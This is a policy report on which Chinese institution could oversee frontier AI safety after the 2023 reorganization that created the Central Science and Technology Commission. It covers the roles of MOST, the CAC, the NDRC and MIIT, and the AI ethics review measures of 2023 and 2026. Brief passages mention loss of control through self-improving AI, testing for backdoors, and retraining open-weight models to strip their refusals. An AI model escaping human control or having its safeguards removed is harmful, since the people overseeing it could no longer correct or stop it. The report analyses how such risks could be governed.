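# Which Chinese institution could oversee frontier AI safety after the 2023 science and technology reorganization

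## How does China make and enforce AI policy, and what would frontier oversight require?

China governs artificial intelligence through Communist Party bodies and government ministries. Some write rules for chatbots, some fund research, and some police computer networks. None has publicly been given both the expertise and the authority to decide that a new AI model is too dangerous to release. In 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC) to lead science and technology policy, and cut back the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) to strategy and planning. This reorganization raised the political rank of science policy but left open which institution, if any, would oversee the safety of the most advanced AI.

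### Party commissions above, ministries below

Two parallel hierarchies govern China, and the Party outranks the state. The state hierarchy is led by the State Council, a cabinet under Premier Li Qiang that oversees the ministries that write regulations, spend money and inspect companies. The Party hierarchy rises from the Central Committee through the Politburo and its small Standing Committee to Xi Jinping, the general secretary. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, Matt Sheehan writes that the Party holds the real political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state organizations.

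Ministries and agencies have issued almost all of China's AI regulations, and the State Council has issued the major development plans, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The bodies above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with regulatory detail.

The Party commissions rank between the top leaders and the ministries. They are standing bodies of senior leaders that set policy for an area and direct the ministries in it. *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, a July 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis by Hope, Johnson and colleagues, gives a probable list of ten Party coordinating bodies, most of them commissions. Xi heads five. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, heads the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads the CSTC. These bodies have great political weight but, as Hope and colleagues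 point out, no legal means of enforcement. To stop a company from releasing a model, a commission would have to work through a ministry or agency that had such means.

In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed rules for the commissions and also told them to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks without taking over other bodies' functions, according to the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation, coordination* (2025).

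The senior leaders on a commission have other jobs and cannot run it day to day, so each commission has an office, which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, likens to a secretariat. The Party often puts this office inside an existing ministry. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) placed the law-based governance commission's office in the Ministry of Justice and the auditing commission's office in the National Audit Office. In other cases, the Party runs one organization under two names. For example, the Central Party School, which trains officials, is also the National Academy of Governance.

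The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, also serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. CAC director Zhuang Rongwen also runs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI…*. Since 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has likewise served as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC).

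One reason for the arrangement is to avoid creating new offices. The Chinese Communist Party's trial regulations on Party working bodies (《中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）》) discouraged new permanent offices for coordinating bodies where an existing organ could take the lead. They also allowed Party bodies to share offices with state organs that had similar duties, provided the Party committee stayed in charge. The Party issued a revised version in December 2025. The host ministry gains regular access to a Politburo-level leader because its officials prepare the commission's business. The title of "office" does not by itself give the ministry more legal power over companies.

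### From leading small group to commission

Commissions grew out of leading small groups, which were looser bodies. *Xi’s Signature Governance Innovation*, published in 2017 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these groups as coordinating policy areas that involve several, occasionally competing, parts of the bureaucracy. At first they collected information, but under Xi they began to shape policy directly. For example, the group on economics and finance bypassed the usual drafting process to add "supply-side reform" to the 13th Five-Year Plan shortly before its publication.

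In March 2018 the Party turned four leading groups into commissions for reform, cyberspace, finance and economics, and foreign affairs. The published plan's stated purpose was to strengthen the Central Committee's "centralized and unified leadership". The plan does not specify what a commission can do that a leading group cannot. The Diplomat (2018) said the precise difference was unclear, but that commissions were most likely higher in rank, more formal and better able to guide policy.

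In *A quick guide to the new Commission on Comprehensive Governance according to Law* (2020), on the blog linglivienna, Ling Li distinguished more sharply between leading groups and commissions, though she called this educated speculation. She suggested that Xi can simply announce a leading group but needs the Central Committee's approval for a commission, and that a commission has its own agents to oversee implementation. The 2018 plan only partly supports her. It also created a new leading group for education, described it in the same terms as the new commissions (a "decision-making and coordinating body"), and gave it a secretariat inside the Ministry of Education. So a leading group can also have formal approval and permanent staff.

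An upgrade from leading group to commission is therefore best read as a signal of rank and permanence. Its practical effects depend on who chairs the body and how strong its office is. In the case most relevant to AI, the cyberspace leading group created in 2014 became a commission under Xi in 2018, with the CAC as its office. The CAC has since become the main author of binding AI rules. The upgrade probably helped, but the CAC also handled online content, which the leadership already cared about a great deal.

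### Who does what

Sheehan and Huld, in *Chinese Government Restructuring Explained*, describe the work of the main state bodies roughly as follows:

- The CAC drafts and enforces most of the binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a state agency despite its name, plans the economy and coordinates AI policy across ministries.
- MOST sets research strategy, funds major national projects and advises the leadership on science.
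- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the industrial use of AI and oversees industrial standards and testing bodies.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, with its Department of Arms Control as internal coordinator.
- The Ministry of Public Security handles the law-enforcement side, including cybercrime and network security.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

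The CAC typically issues binding AI rules, with other ministries as co-signatories. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under CAC guidance and writes technical standards for what companies should test. Before a company opens a generative AI service to the public, it files the service with the CAC, which assesses and registers it. Sheehan writes that the CAC concentrated on political content for most of the past five years. The CAC and the bodies under itturned to other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, only in the last two years or so.

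### Published mandates and private reports

The evidence for the NDRC's role is weaker than for that of the CAC, which has issued regulations anyone can read. No public document gives the NDRC its coordinating role. Sheehan reports that top leaders apparently assigned it after ChatGPT's debut exposed a gap with the United States. He has also heard, but cannot confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group across the government. Publicly, the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023 and has been assigned to lead the AI+ plan. These facts fit his account but do not show whether other ministries defer to the NDRC when they disagree with it.

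Even basic facts about the Party's coordinating bodies are hard to establish. The CSIS researchers counted 39 leading groups in mid-2015. Two years later, after searching every public source they could find, they counted 83. Of these, 54 dated from before Xi took power in late 2012, so the first count must have missed at least 15 groups that already existed. The researchers thought they were probably still missing others. No official list of the Party's current decision-making and coordinating bodies has ever appeared, and the ten names that Hope and colleagues give come from an online encyclopedia.

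Motives are even harder to establish. Hope and colleagues found two opposite readings of the June 2025 Politburo readout. Its warning against taking over others' functions could express Xi's wish for better execution or be a rebuke of him. They add that outside analysts have a poor record of judging such struggles as they happen. Claims about which leader or ministry is "winning" AI policy deserve the same caution. A published mandate should count for more than a remark an analyst heard in Beijing, even though the remark may reveal more.

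### What counts as a frontier risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, was one in mid-2026. According to the Asia Society, the US government used export-control law at that time to bar foreign nationals from using it. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so a rule that named particular models would soon go out of date.

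Frontier-model risk evaluation means testing whether such a model could enable or cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons misuse, or loss of control. In the clearest example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and US national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 for their potential to help spread nuclear and radiological weapons. Much of what is called AI safety testing covers other risks. A July 2026 *South China Morning Post* article, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), describes a state-led benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements). A model could do well on both and still give competent help to someone culturing a pathogen.

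Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or reverse. This could happen if an AI system improved itself with little or no human involvement until its developers no longer understood it well enough to control it. Britain's prime minister raised that possibility on 30 November 2026, China's state news agency reported (Zhang, 2026, *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*).

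Chinese officials give uneven attention to the risk of losing control of AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to control AI risks, stronger security reviews and specific AI laws. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists dangers ranging from political rumours and espionage to cheap, sophisticated cyberattacks, but does not include loss of control. A security ministry and a research laboratory would bring different ideas of danger to frontier oversight.

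### Five functions, and one model release

In a July 2026 analysis, the Asia Society divides frontier AI governance into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and political authorization. It finds that no US agency combines all five. It also finds that no Chinese body both specializes in evaluating frontier risk and holds authority across the other functions, a mismatch it calls the expertise-authority gap.

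Suppose a Chinese company is about to publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The company's engineers suspect that the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids.

Someone outside the company first has to check whether the engineers are right. For a technical evaluation, specialists would need the model before its release, with enough time and computing power to run it against copies of real systems and compare its results with what attackers can already do unaided. Because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, the testers would have to try that too. China has the outline of a procedure for AI in general. TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to risks and countermeasures, on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In CCTV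 News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official of a research institute that helped write the framework described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, an official from a CAC technical centre acknowledged gaps in regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the safety of models' guardrails.

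To judge whether a test result shows a danger to the country, national-security reviewers would need information that the testers do not have, such as which grid operators run the vulnerable software, whether hostile services already have the same capability, and how fast the flaws can be repaired. In China, the two security ministries and the military hold that information. The United States began to build such a review in June 2026, with an executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release for classified evaluation. The scheme is voluntary and deals mainly with cyber risks.

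An industrial policy review would assess how much blocking or delaying a release would harm the company and the firms planning to build on its model. It would also assess whether a narrower release, through a hosted service that the company can monitor, would keep most of the benefit. The NDRC and MIIT know the most about these questions, but they also have the most reason to want the model released.

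Oversight would also require diplomatic coordination, because models can be downloaded across borders within minutes. The Foreign Ministry might need to warn other governments about a model's flaws or answer their questions after an attack. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House announced a US-China dialogue on advanced AI and a communication channel for incidents. Chinese diplomats could use the channel only if testers gave them findings and a senior official let them share them.

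Political authorization is the decision to publish a model or to delay, restrict or forbid its release. Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot give one another orders, so a dispute between, say, MIIT and the Ministry of State Security would probably have to go up to a commission or a member of the Standing Committee. The Asia Society's list has no separate entry for enforcement, but the distinction between authorization and enforcement matters in China because a commission can settle a dispute among ministries, while a regulator still needs legal grounds to make the company comply. For an open-weight model, the regulator needs those grounds before publication, because no later order can recall the copies.

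One institution does not have to perform all five functions. Other ministries can provide industrial and diplomatic advice and do much of the security review. Evaluation and authorization are harder to separate, because a leader who cannot interpret the test results depends entirely on whoever explains them, and a laboratory whose findings no one is required to act on can only publish a warning.

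## What did the 2023 reorganization change?

The 2023 reorganization moved control of science policy from the State Council to the Party and spread much of MOST's routine work among other ministries. It gave no institution the task of evaluating AI models or authorizing their release. Its main purpose was to help China master technologies that the United States was trying to withhold.

The Party's Central Committee adopted the overall design. The State Council then submitted the portion about its own ministries to the National People's Congress, the legislature, which passed it on 10 March 2023. Legislators did not vote on the CSTC, because it belonged to the Party portion. Beijing Review's *Cabinet reshuffle* counts the 2023 changes as the ninth reorganization of the State Council since 1978 and the largest since 2018. The full *Plan for the Reform of Party and State Institutions* (2023)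 appeared on 16 March. Central institutions had until the end of 2023 to make the changes, and local ones had until the end of 2024. Central bodies had to give up 5 percent of their staff posts, most of which would go to priority work elsewhere.

### A commission in place of four leading groups

The CSTC replaced four leading groups, which had dealt separately with national laboratories, general science policy, reform of the research system and the long-term science plan. Under the reform plan, the commission deliberates on national science strategies and policies, chooses major research projects, decides the overall arrangement of national laboratories and coordinates military with civilian research. It is formally a "decision-making and coordinating body" of the Central Committee.

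*Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) describes the CSTC as an upgrade in three ways. The CSTC is a commission, while its predecessors were leading groups; it belongs to the Party; and it combines several earlier mandates. Its immediate predecessor, created in 2018, was a State Council group under Premier Li Keqiang. The paper also says that the CSTC can issue regulations in its own name, which a leading group cannot. The formal title is weaker evidence of new power, since the education leading group has it too.

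The same paper compares the CSTC with three earlier bodies that Chinese leaders created in response to foreign threats. The first, set up in 1962 after the split with the Soviet Union, coordinated 26 ministries and 900 other entities in building nuclear weapons and missiles. The second followed the Western sanctions of 1989, and the third the US bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999. All three existed to get difficult technologies built faster. If the comparison holds, the CSTC would need a substantially different mandate before it could be expected to restrain a technology.

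The Party did not announce the CSTC's leader or members. Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair it, as did Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States*, but on 25 June 2024 Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024), a report on a science conference, identified Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as the commission's director. Ding trained as an engineer and spent nearly two decades in Shanghai as a materials researcher and science administrator, according to Goodrich's *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (2024). Goodrich thinks Xi wanted someone who knew the field. Asia Society analyst Neil Thomas suggested a different but compatible explanation, reported in Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*, that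 Xi felt secure enough to delegate.

The date of the commission's first meeting is uncertain. On 17 July 2023, MOST said on its website that officials were studying the outcome of "the first meeting". Zheng writes in *China's new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance* that state media drew attention to the post only in August. The Diplomat dated the meeting to 10 July, while Trivium China's *Hush, hush, hurry hurry sci-tech come to Xi* (2023) placed it in the spring. July seems somewhat more likely, because Naughton and colleagues had found no public sign of activity by mid-June. Goodrich inferred from later provincial reports that the commission meets about once a quarter.

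### The ministry as the commission's office

MOST had housed the office of the previous State Council leading group since 2018. In 2023 the whole ministry took on the duties of the CSTC's office. Unlike the leading group, the CSTC is a Party body. MOST also remained an ordinary ministry under the State Council.

Yin Hejun was minister of science and technology in July 2026, when Beijing Municipal Government (2026) listed him among the guests at an event. There is weaker evidence that he also directs the CSTC's office. A reference article, *Central Science and Technology Commission*, gives him that title, but Goodrich writes only that the minister is thought to hold it. Holding both posts would match the arrangement at the CAC.

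### What the ministry lost and kept

The reform plan distributed a long list of MOST's functions and four of its subordinate centres:

| What MOST gave up | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Plans and policies for agricultural science; guidance of rural technology | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Plans and policies for science serving social development, including health and the environment | NDRC, Ministry of Ecology and Environment, National Health Commission and others |
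| Plans and policies for high-tech industry; guidance of high-tech zones, technology markets and science services | MIIT |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
| China Rural Technology Development Center | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| China National Center for Biotechnology Development | National Health Commission |
| High Technology Research and Development Center; Administrative Center for China's Agenda 21 | National Natural Science Foundation |

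In October 2023 the leadership published matching changes to the duties of MIIT, the health commission and the environment ministry, as Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023) reported.

Naughton and colleagues think the high-tech zones were probably the most consequential loss. In 2020 the 169 zones produced 13.3 percent of China's GDP, and firms in them accounted for 49 percent of corporate research spending. Losing the zones deprived MOST of money and of a large group of local officials eager to please it. Some accounts from 2023 described the transfer to MIIT as still contested.

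The four centres in the table managed research projects by issuing guidelines, assessing proposals and monitoring the work. Reformers wanted to separate "athletes from referees", so that the ministry that set research policy would no longer run projects itself. The 2018 reorganization had the same aim, but MOST kept direct control of four of the eight agencies that managed projects. Rao Yi, a biologist at Peking University, had called for a similar change in a 2004 *Nature* article with two co-authors. They complained that MOST's administrators lacked the expertise to deal with practical technical questions but had power over scientists who had it.

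MOST lost less funding than the list suggests. According to Naughton and colleagues, the four centres had science budgets of about 24 billion yuan in 2022. About 19 billion of this belonged to the two that moved to the National Natural Science Foundation. MOST no longer runs the centres' projects, but it still supervises the foundation.

The plan left MOST with strategic planning, reform of the research system, coordination of resources, policy and regulation, and inspection. It also listed eleven areas of work the ministry would keep, including basic research, national laboratories, major national projects, research integrity and international scientific cooperation. The major projects include one on "new generation artificial intelligence", so MOST kept a role in funding AI research after MIIT took over policy for high-tech industry.

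The reorganization strengthened MOST's role in building what officials call the new-style whole-of-nation system, in which the government names a target, often a finished product, and assembles companies, laboratories and universities to reach it. Naughton and colleagues give the example of a project on gallium nitride chips for high-frequency devices, with 21 participants led by a state-owned electronics group.

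### A data agency under the economic planners

The same reform created the National Data Administration under the NDRC. The agency coordinates the basic rules for using and trading data, the sharing and development of data resources, and plans for the digital economy.

Some of its duties came from the NDRC itself, including the national big-data strategy and the planning of digital infrastructure. Others came from the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party side of the CAC. According to the reform plan, that office gave up:

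- drafting the plan for "Digital China", the programme to digitize the economy and government
- coordinating the use of information technology in public services and social governance
- coordinating smart cities
- coordinating the development and sharing of important national information resources
- connecting information systems across sectors and departments

Data security, personal information and online content are not on the list. The CAC therefore lost tasks that promoted the use of data but kept its powers to control it. These included powers under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which had made it a "super-regulator" by 2023, according to The Diplomat. Creating the data agency did not weaken the CAC's claim to regulate AI services, and may have made its role as a regulator clearer.

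The promotional side has since grown. On 20 October 2026, Ding unveiled China National Data Group, a state-owned company that will develop data resources and support AI. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) lists the State Council, three telecom operators and two power-grid companies among the company's founders. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, was previously a deputy head of the National Data Administration. Ding told the company to balance development and security, a standard formula in Chinese policy, but the company's announced purposes are commercial and technical.

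### Why the leadership did it

Xiao Jie, secretary-general of the State Council, explained the reform to legislators on 7 March 2023. He cited international competition in science and technology and "external containment and suppression". He argued that to overcome these, China had to organize its researchers better, master key technologies and become self-reliant sooner. Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023) also linked the reform to self-reliance in its headline.

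Naughton and colleagues accept this explanation, but they also see the CSTC as the body directing China's response to American sanctions and expect it to subordinate research to security. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023), a National University of Singapore brief, puts more weight on administrative failure. Qian argues that ministries coordinated badly under the State Council and that the system allocated research money poorly, which left China without breakthroughs in "chokepoint" technologies, for which it depended on foreign suppliers. In Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023), Xue Lan of Tsinghua University likewise stressed the need for better top-level design. At the time, national research tasks were scattered among many ministries, each with its own plans and projects.

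*The Technocracy* (2024), from the US think tank MacroPolo, focuses on who controls funding. It argues that earlier leading groups struggled to coordinate agencies of roughly equal rank, and that the CSTC avoids this problem because it can allocate funds and is led by a member of the Politburo Standing Committee.

These explanations are compatible, but they account for different parts of the reform. Complaints about MOST's handling of research projects went back to at least 2004, and the 2018 reorganization had already tried to address them. American technology controls therefore explain the reform's urgency and the Party's decision to take charge better than they explain why MOST had to give up its project agencies.

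### Safety in the reform documents

The full text of the reform plan never mentions artificial intelligence. Its articles on the CSTC, MOST and the data agency do not provide for testing dangerous technologies, licensing them or keeping them off the market. MOST kept responsibility for a system of "supervision and evaluation", but that system concerns research. One Chinese specialist cited by Naughton and colleagues expected it to help reduce fraud and waste in projects.

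The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission is the closest body to a safety overseer. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, moved the commission from the State Council to the CSTC and made it an "academic and professional expert committee". This brought it closer to the Party leadership, but it lost its status as a coordinating body among ministries. Ethics rules now also go through the CSTC, which approved the trial measures for ethics review that MOST and nine other bodies issued in September 2023.

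When the plan's drafters wanted a regulator, as they did in finance, they created an agency with enforcement duties. The new National Financial Regulatory Administration is responsible for supervising nearly all of the industry outside securities, managing risks and punishing violations. The plan also set up a separate Party commission to coordinate financial policy at a high level, whereas science policy got only a high-level coordinating body.

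The plan's drafters were probably not thinking about frontier models at all, so this omission is not good evidence of a decision against AI oversight. The redesign of the science system had been under way since 2018, according to Naughton and colleagues, and the plan appeared only a few months after ChatGPT. But no institution can cite the 2023 reform as its mandate to control frontier models.

### Was the ministry promoted or demoted?

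Analysts disagreed from the start about whether the reform had weakened or strengthened MOST. The Diplomat wrote in August 2023 that the ministry had lost strategy and policy to the CSTC and would be "relegated" to handling the commission's administration. CSET also called the ministry "weakened". But Trivium China argued that closer ties to the Party gave MOST more authority over other agencies, and Asia Society described it as leaner but more powerful.

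The first group focused mainly on what MOST had lost, and the second on the new body it served. Naughton and colleagues judged that the reform both strengthened the ministry's core mission and reduced its budget and the range of its responsibilities. They also saw the reform as a tacit admission that MOST had not met the high expectations of 2018.

Evidence from 2024 supports the view that MOST gained influence over other ministries. MacroPolo found that the CSTC had worked through MOST to make MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopt new guidelines for the National Key R&D Projects, a large group of state-funded programmes. The guidelines emphasized the CSTC's oversight. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules to keep its projects eligible for central funding. According to Goodrich, ministries report on their projects to the CSTC's office twice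 a year. The office also reviews projects with the finance ministry and approved a new laboratory for extracting very deep oil in Xinjiang.

In these examples, MOST does more than clerical work for the commission, but all of them concern public research money. MOST can influence an institute or another ministry because it has a say in whether their projects get funded. A company that trains a frontier model with its own money has no such funding to lose, and nothing in these guidelines would let MOST stop it from releasing the model.

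The Diplomat expected the CSTC to gain wider powers over time and predicted that it would probably follow the CAC and become a "super-agency" with control over research and industry, backed by legislation. The public record does not show this happening with AI. In September 2024 Goodrich found almost no public reference to the CSTC in connection with AI or semiconductors, though he was nearly certain it was working on both privately. Meetings of its provincial counterparts dealt mainly with bottleneck technologies and Party leadership of science.

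Ding's public remarks in 2026 had a similar emphasis. In January, when he was still the CSTC's director, he urged greater technological self-reliance at a national science conference (Xinhua, *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress*, 2026). In April he called for self-reliance and open international cooperation in AI (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation*, 2026). In a July speech to China's two main scientific academies, he presented AI as a way to speed up discovery. The official summary, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), does not mention AI safety. Such summaries leave out a great deal, and Ding may well discuss AI risks in closed meetings. But the state security minister's call for an AI risk control system, reported by China Daily, came three and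 a half years after the reorganization.

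## Could the science commission and its ministry become the overseer?

No published rule lets the CSTC or MOST license or inspect an AI model, and by 2026 MIIT had taken the lead on ethics review for AI. The CSTC and MOST had looked like natural candidates to oversee frontier AI after the 2023 reorganization because MOST had helped shape China's AI plans and led the push for compulsory ethics reviews, and its new role gave it direct access to the Politburo Standing Committee.

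### From a development plan to ethics review

MOST's early work on AI mainly promoted the technology. In 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Sheehan thinks MOST was probably the plan's lead author and has no doubt that it led its implementation.

An expert committee under MOST then wrote principles for governing AI and, in September 2021, the more detailed *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. One requirement comes close to today's concern about loss of control: people must be able to halt an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. Both documents were guidance, and no inspectors enforced them. Still, Sheehan finds that some of the experts'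 language survived in later documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China proposed to other governments in 2023.

MOST also worked on binding rules. In July 2021 it published draft opinions on science ethics in general. The General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), which gave it the backing of the Party centre and the cabinet. In September 2023, with the CSTC's approval, MOST followed with a detailed procedure in its *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). Since 1 December 2023, any organization whose work in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches on ethically sensitive areas has had to set up an ethics committee.

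The 2023 measures gave MOST "overall guidance" of ethics oversight but left supervision to the provinces and the ministry in charge of each industry. If an organization breaks the rules, its supervising body investigates. If it has no supervising body, which may be true of a private company, the provincial science department organizes the investigation. For a project with government funding, the department that manages the project investigates and punishes. MOST keeps the list of especially sensitive research, runs a national register and interprets the rules.

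### How MIIT took the lead on AI

In August 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft of separate rules for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). Eleven bodies sponsored it, with MIIT first. Only the draft appeared in 2025, although Sheehan dates the final rule to that year. The final text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), is document number 75, dated 20 March 2026, and took effect on issue. Accounts of its public release differ by a day or so, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported it on 3 April.

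The notice reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists ten signatories. MIIT comes first, followed by the NDRC, the Ministry of Education and MOST. The others are the agriculture ministry, the health commission, the central bank, the CAC, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. The financial regulator, which had sponsored the draft, did not sign.

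| | 2023 measures (all sensitive research) | 2026 measures (AI only) |
|---|---|---|
| First signatory | MOST | MIIT |
| Publishes the list of projects that outside experts must re-examine | MOST | MIIT and MOST, with other departments |
| Interprets the rules | MOST | MIIT, with other departments |
| Leads AI ethics governance | No separate provision | MIIT, with other departments |
| Role of the CAC and NDRC | Did not sign | Both signed |

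MOST still provides overall guidance on science ethics under the 2026 measures. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a briefing for European standards bodies, therefore describes MOST as the coordinator, with MIIT and others carrying out the rules. That is accurate for science ethics as a whole, but the measures make MIIT responsible for AI. MIIT acted on this in May 2026 by starting a pilot programme in provinces that have national pilot zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

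None of these documents explains why MIIT replaced MOST at the head of the list. The most likely reason is that MIIT took over high-tech industry policy in 2023, and the general ethics measures already left supervision to the ministry in charge of each industry. If so, MOST wrote a framework for all of science and MIIT then took charge of the part that concerned its own companies, which doesn't mean that MOST lost a contest over AI safety.

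### What an ethics committee must review

Under the 2026 measures, the first reviewers work for the developer. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do AI research must set up their own review committees, with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organization without a capable committee can hire an outside service centre to do the review.

The project leader submits a plan that covers the algorithms, the sources of data, the methods of testing, the expected product and its likely users. The application also has to include a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow the rules. At least five committee members then meet to consider the project. The full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) sets out six subjects for them to examine:

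- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** how the developer chose the training data and what it has done to prevent discrimination.
- **Controllability:** whether the system stays reliable in extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
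- **Transparency:** whether the developer discloses the system's purpose, workings and possible risks.
- **Accountability:** whether logs make it possible to trace what happened at each stage.
- **Privacy:** whether the developer protects personal data.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee. After approval, the committee checks the project at least once a year in most cases and can suspend or end it. Two members are enough to review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In a public emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours.

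Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of pharmaceuticals or medical research. The comparison with medical research is fair, since hospitals also rely on their own ethics committees, but the one with pharmaceuticals goes too far. A drug company needs a government regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, while most AI projects under these measures need only the approval of a committee that the developer appointed or hired.

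Controllability is the subject closest to frontier risk, but the measures set no threshold for dangerous capabilities and do not require the committee to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. A careful committee could raise such questions when it considers risks and benefits, but the measures would also allow a committee to approve the model without raising them, after reading about its data protection and logs.

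### When outside experts must look again

Three kinds of AI project need a second review by outside experts: those developing systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilize people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. All three come, with little change, from MOST's 2023 list, which also had four categories on biology and medicine.

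A developer can apply for the second review only after its committee or service centre has passed the project, as China Electronics News explains. Central state-owned companies and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the ministry responsible for them, and everyone else applies to the province. The ministry or province assembles a panel, which under the 2023 measures has at least five respected specialists in the field as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee cannot take part. Within 30 days, the panel decides whether the first opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable, with approval requiring two-thirds of its members. The developer's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

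The panel reviews another committee's judgment. It can ask the researchers to explain their work, but the 2023 measures neither require it to test the model nor give it secure access to the model's parameters. The measures also direct panels to consider the "actual situation" of China's scientific development when they judge whether a risk assessment was reasonable. A panel could take this as a reason to be lenient towards a project of national importance.

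The 2026 measures let a project skip the second review if it already goes through registration, filing or administrative approval and the regulator checks ethics as part of that process. The measures name generative AI services as one such area. A company whose model can sway public opinion might therefore deal with the CAC and never go before a panel set up under the ethics rules.

In the earlier example, a company is about to publish an open-weight model that may be able to find flaws in power-grid software. The ethics rules would apply to this company before publication because they cover research and development. Its engineers would have to report the new risk, and its committee could stop the project. It is less clear that outside experts would see the model, because a general-purpose model does not obviously count as a decision-making system for dangerous settings, and hacking ability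 is not on the list. If the committee decided to go ahead, the measures would give MOST no power to overrule it.

### Why the CSTC and MOST might get the job

The greatest advantage of the CSTC and MOST is their access to the leadership. MacroPolo argues that because MOST now serves as the CSTC's office, other agencies will read anything MOST issues as the will of the Politburo Standing Committee. If testers found something alarming, MOST could bring it to a top leader without first persuading another ministry. The CSTC may also be a good place to settle disputes. Naughton and colleagues expected its members to include the main economic ministers, the heads of the two scientific academies and representatives of the military.

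Ding Xuexiang, then the CSTC's director, spoke about AI risk in unusually strong terms at Davos in January 2025. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected danger, and said that a driver without reliable brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that officials rarely use the "gray rhino" label and that in finance its use has coincided with concrete government action. But Ding was addressing a foreign audience, and he proposed a central role in AI governance for the United Nations.

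MOST can also learn about research before any product exists. Within 30 days of approving a project on the sensitive list, an organization must enter its plan and the results of its reviews in the national register that MOST runs. Annual reports are due by 31 March. The CAC's filing procedure begins much later, when a company prepares to offer a service to the public. This difference could be important for frontier AI, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. However, each developer's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list, which weakens the register.

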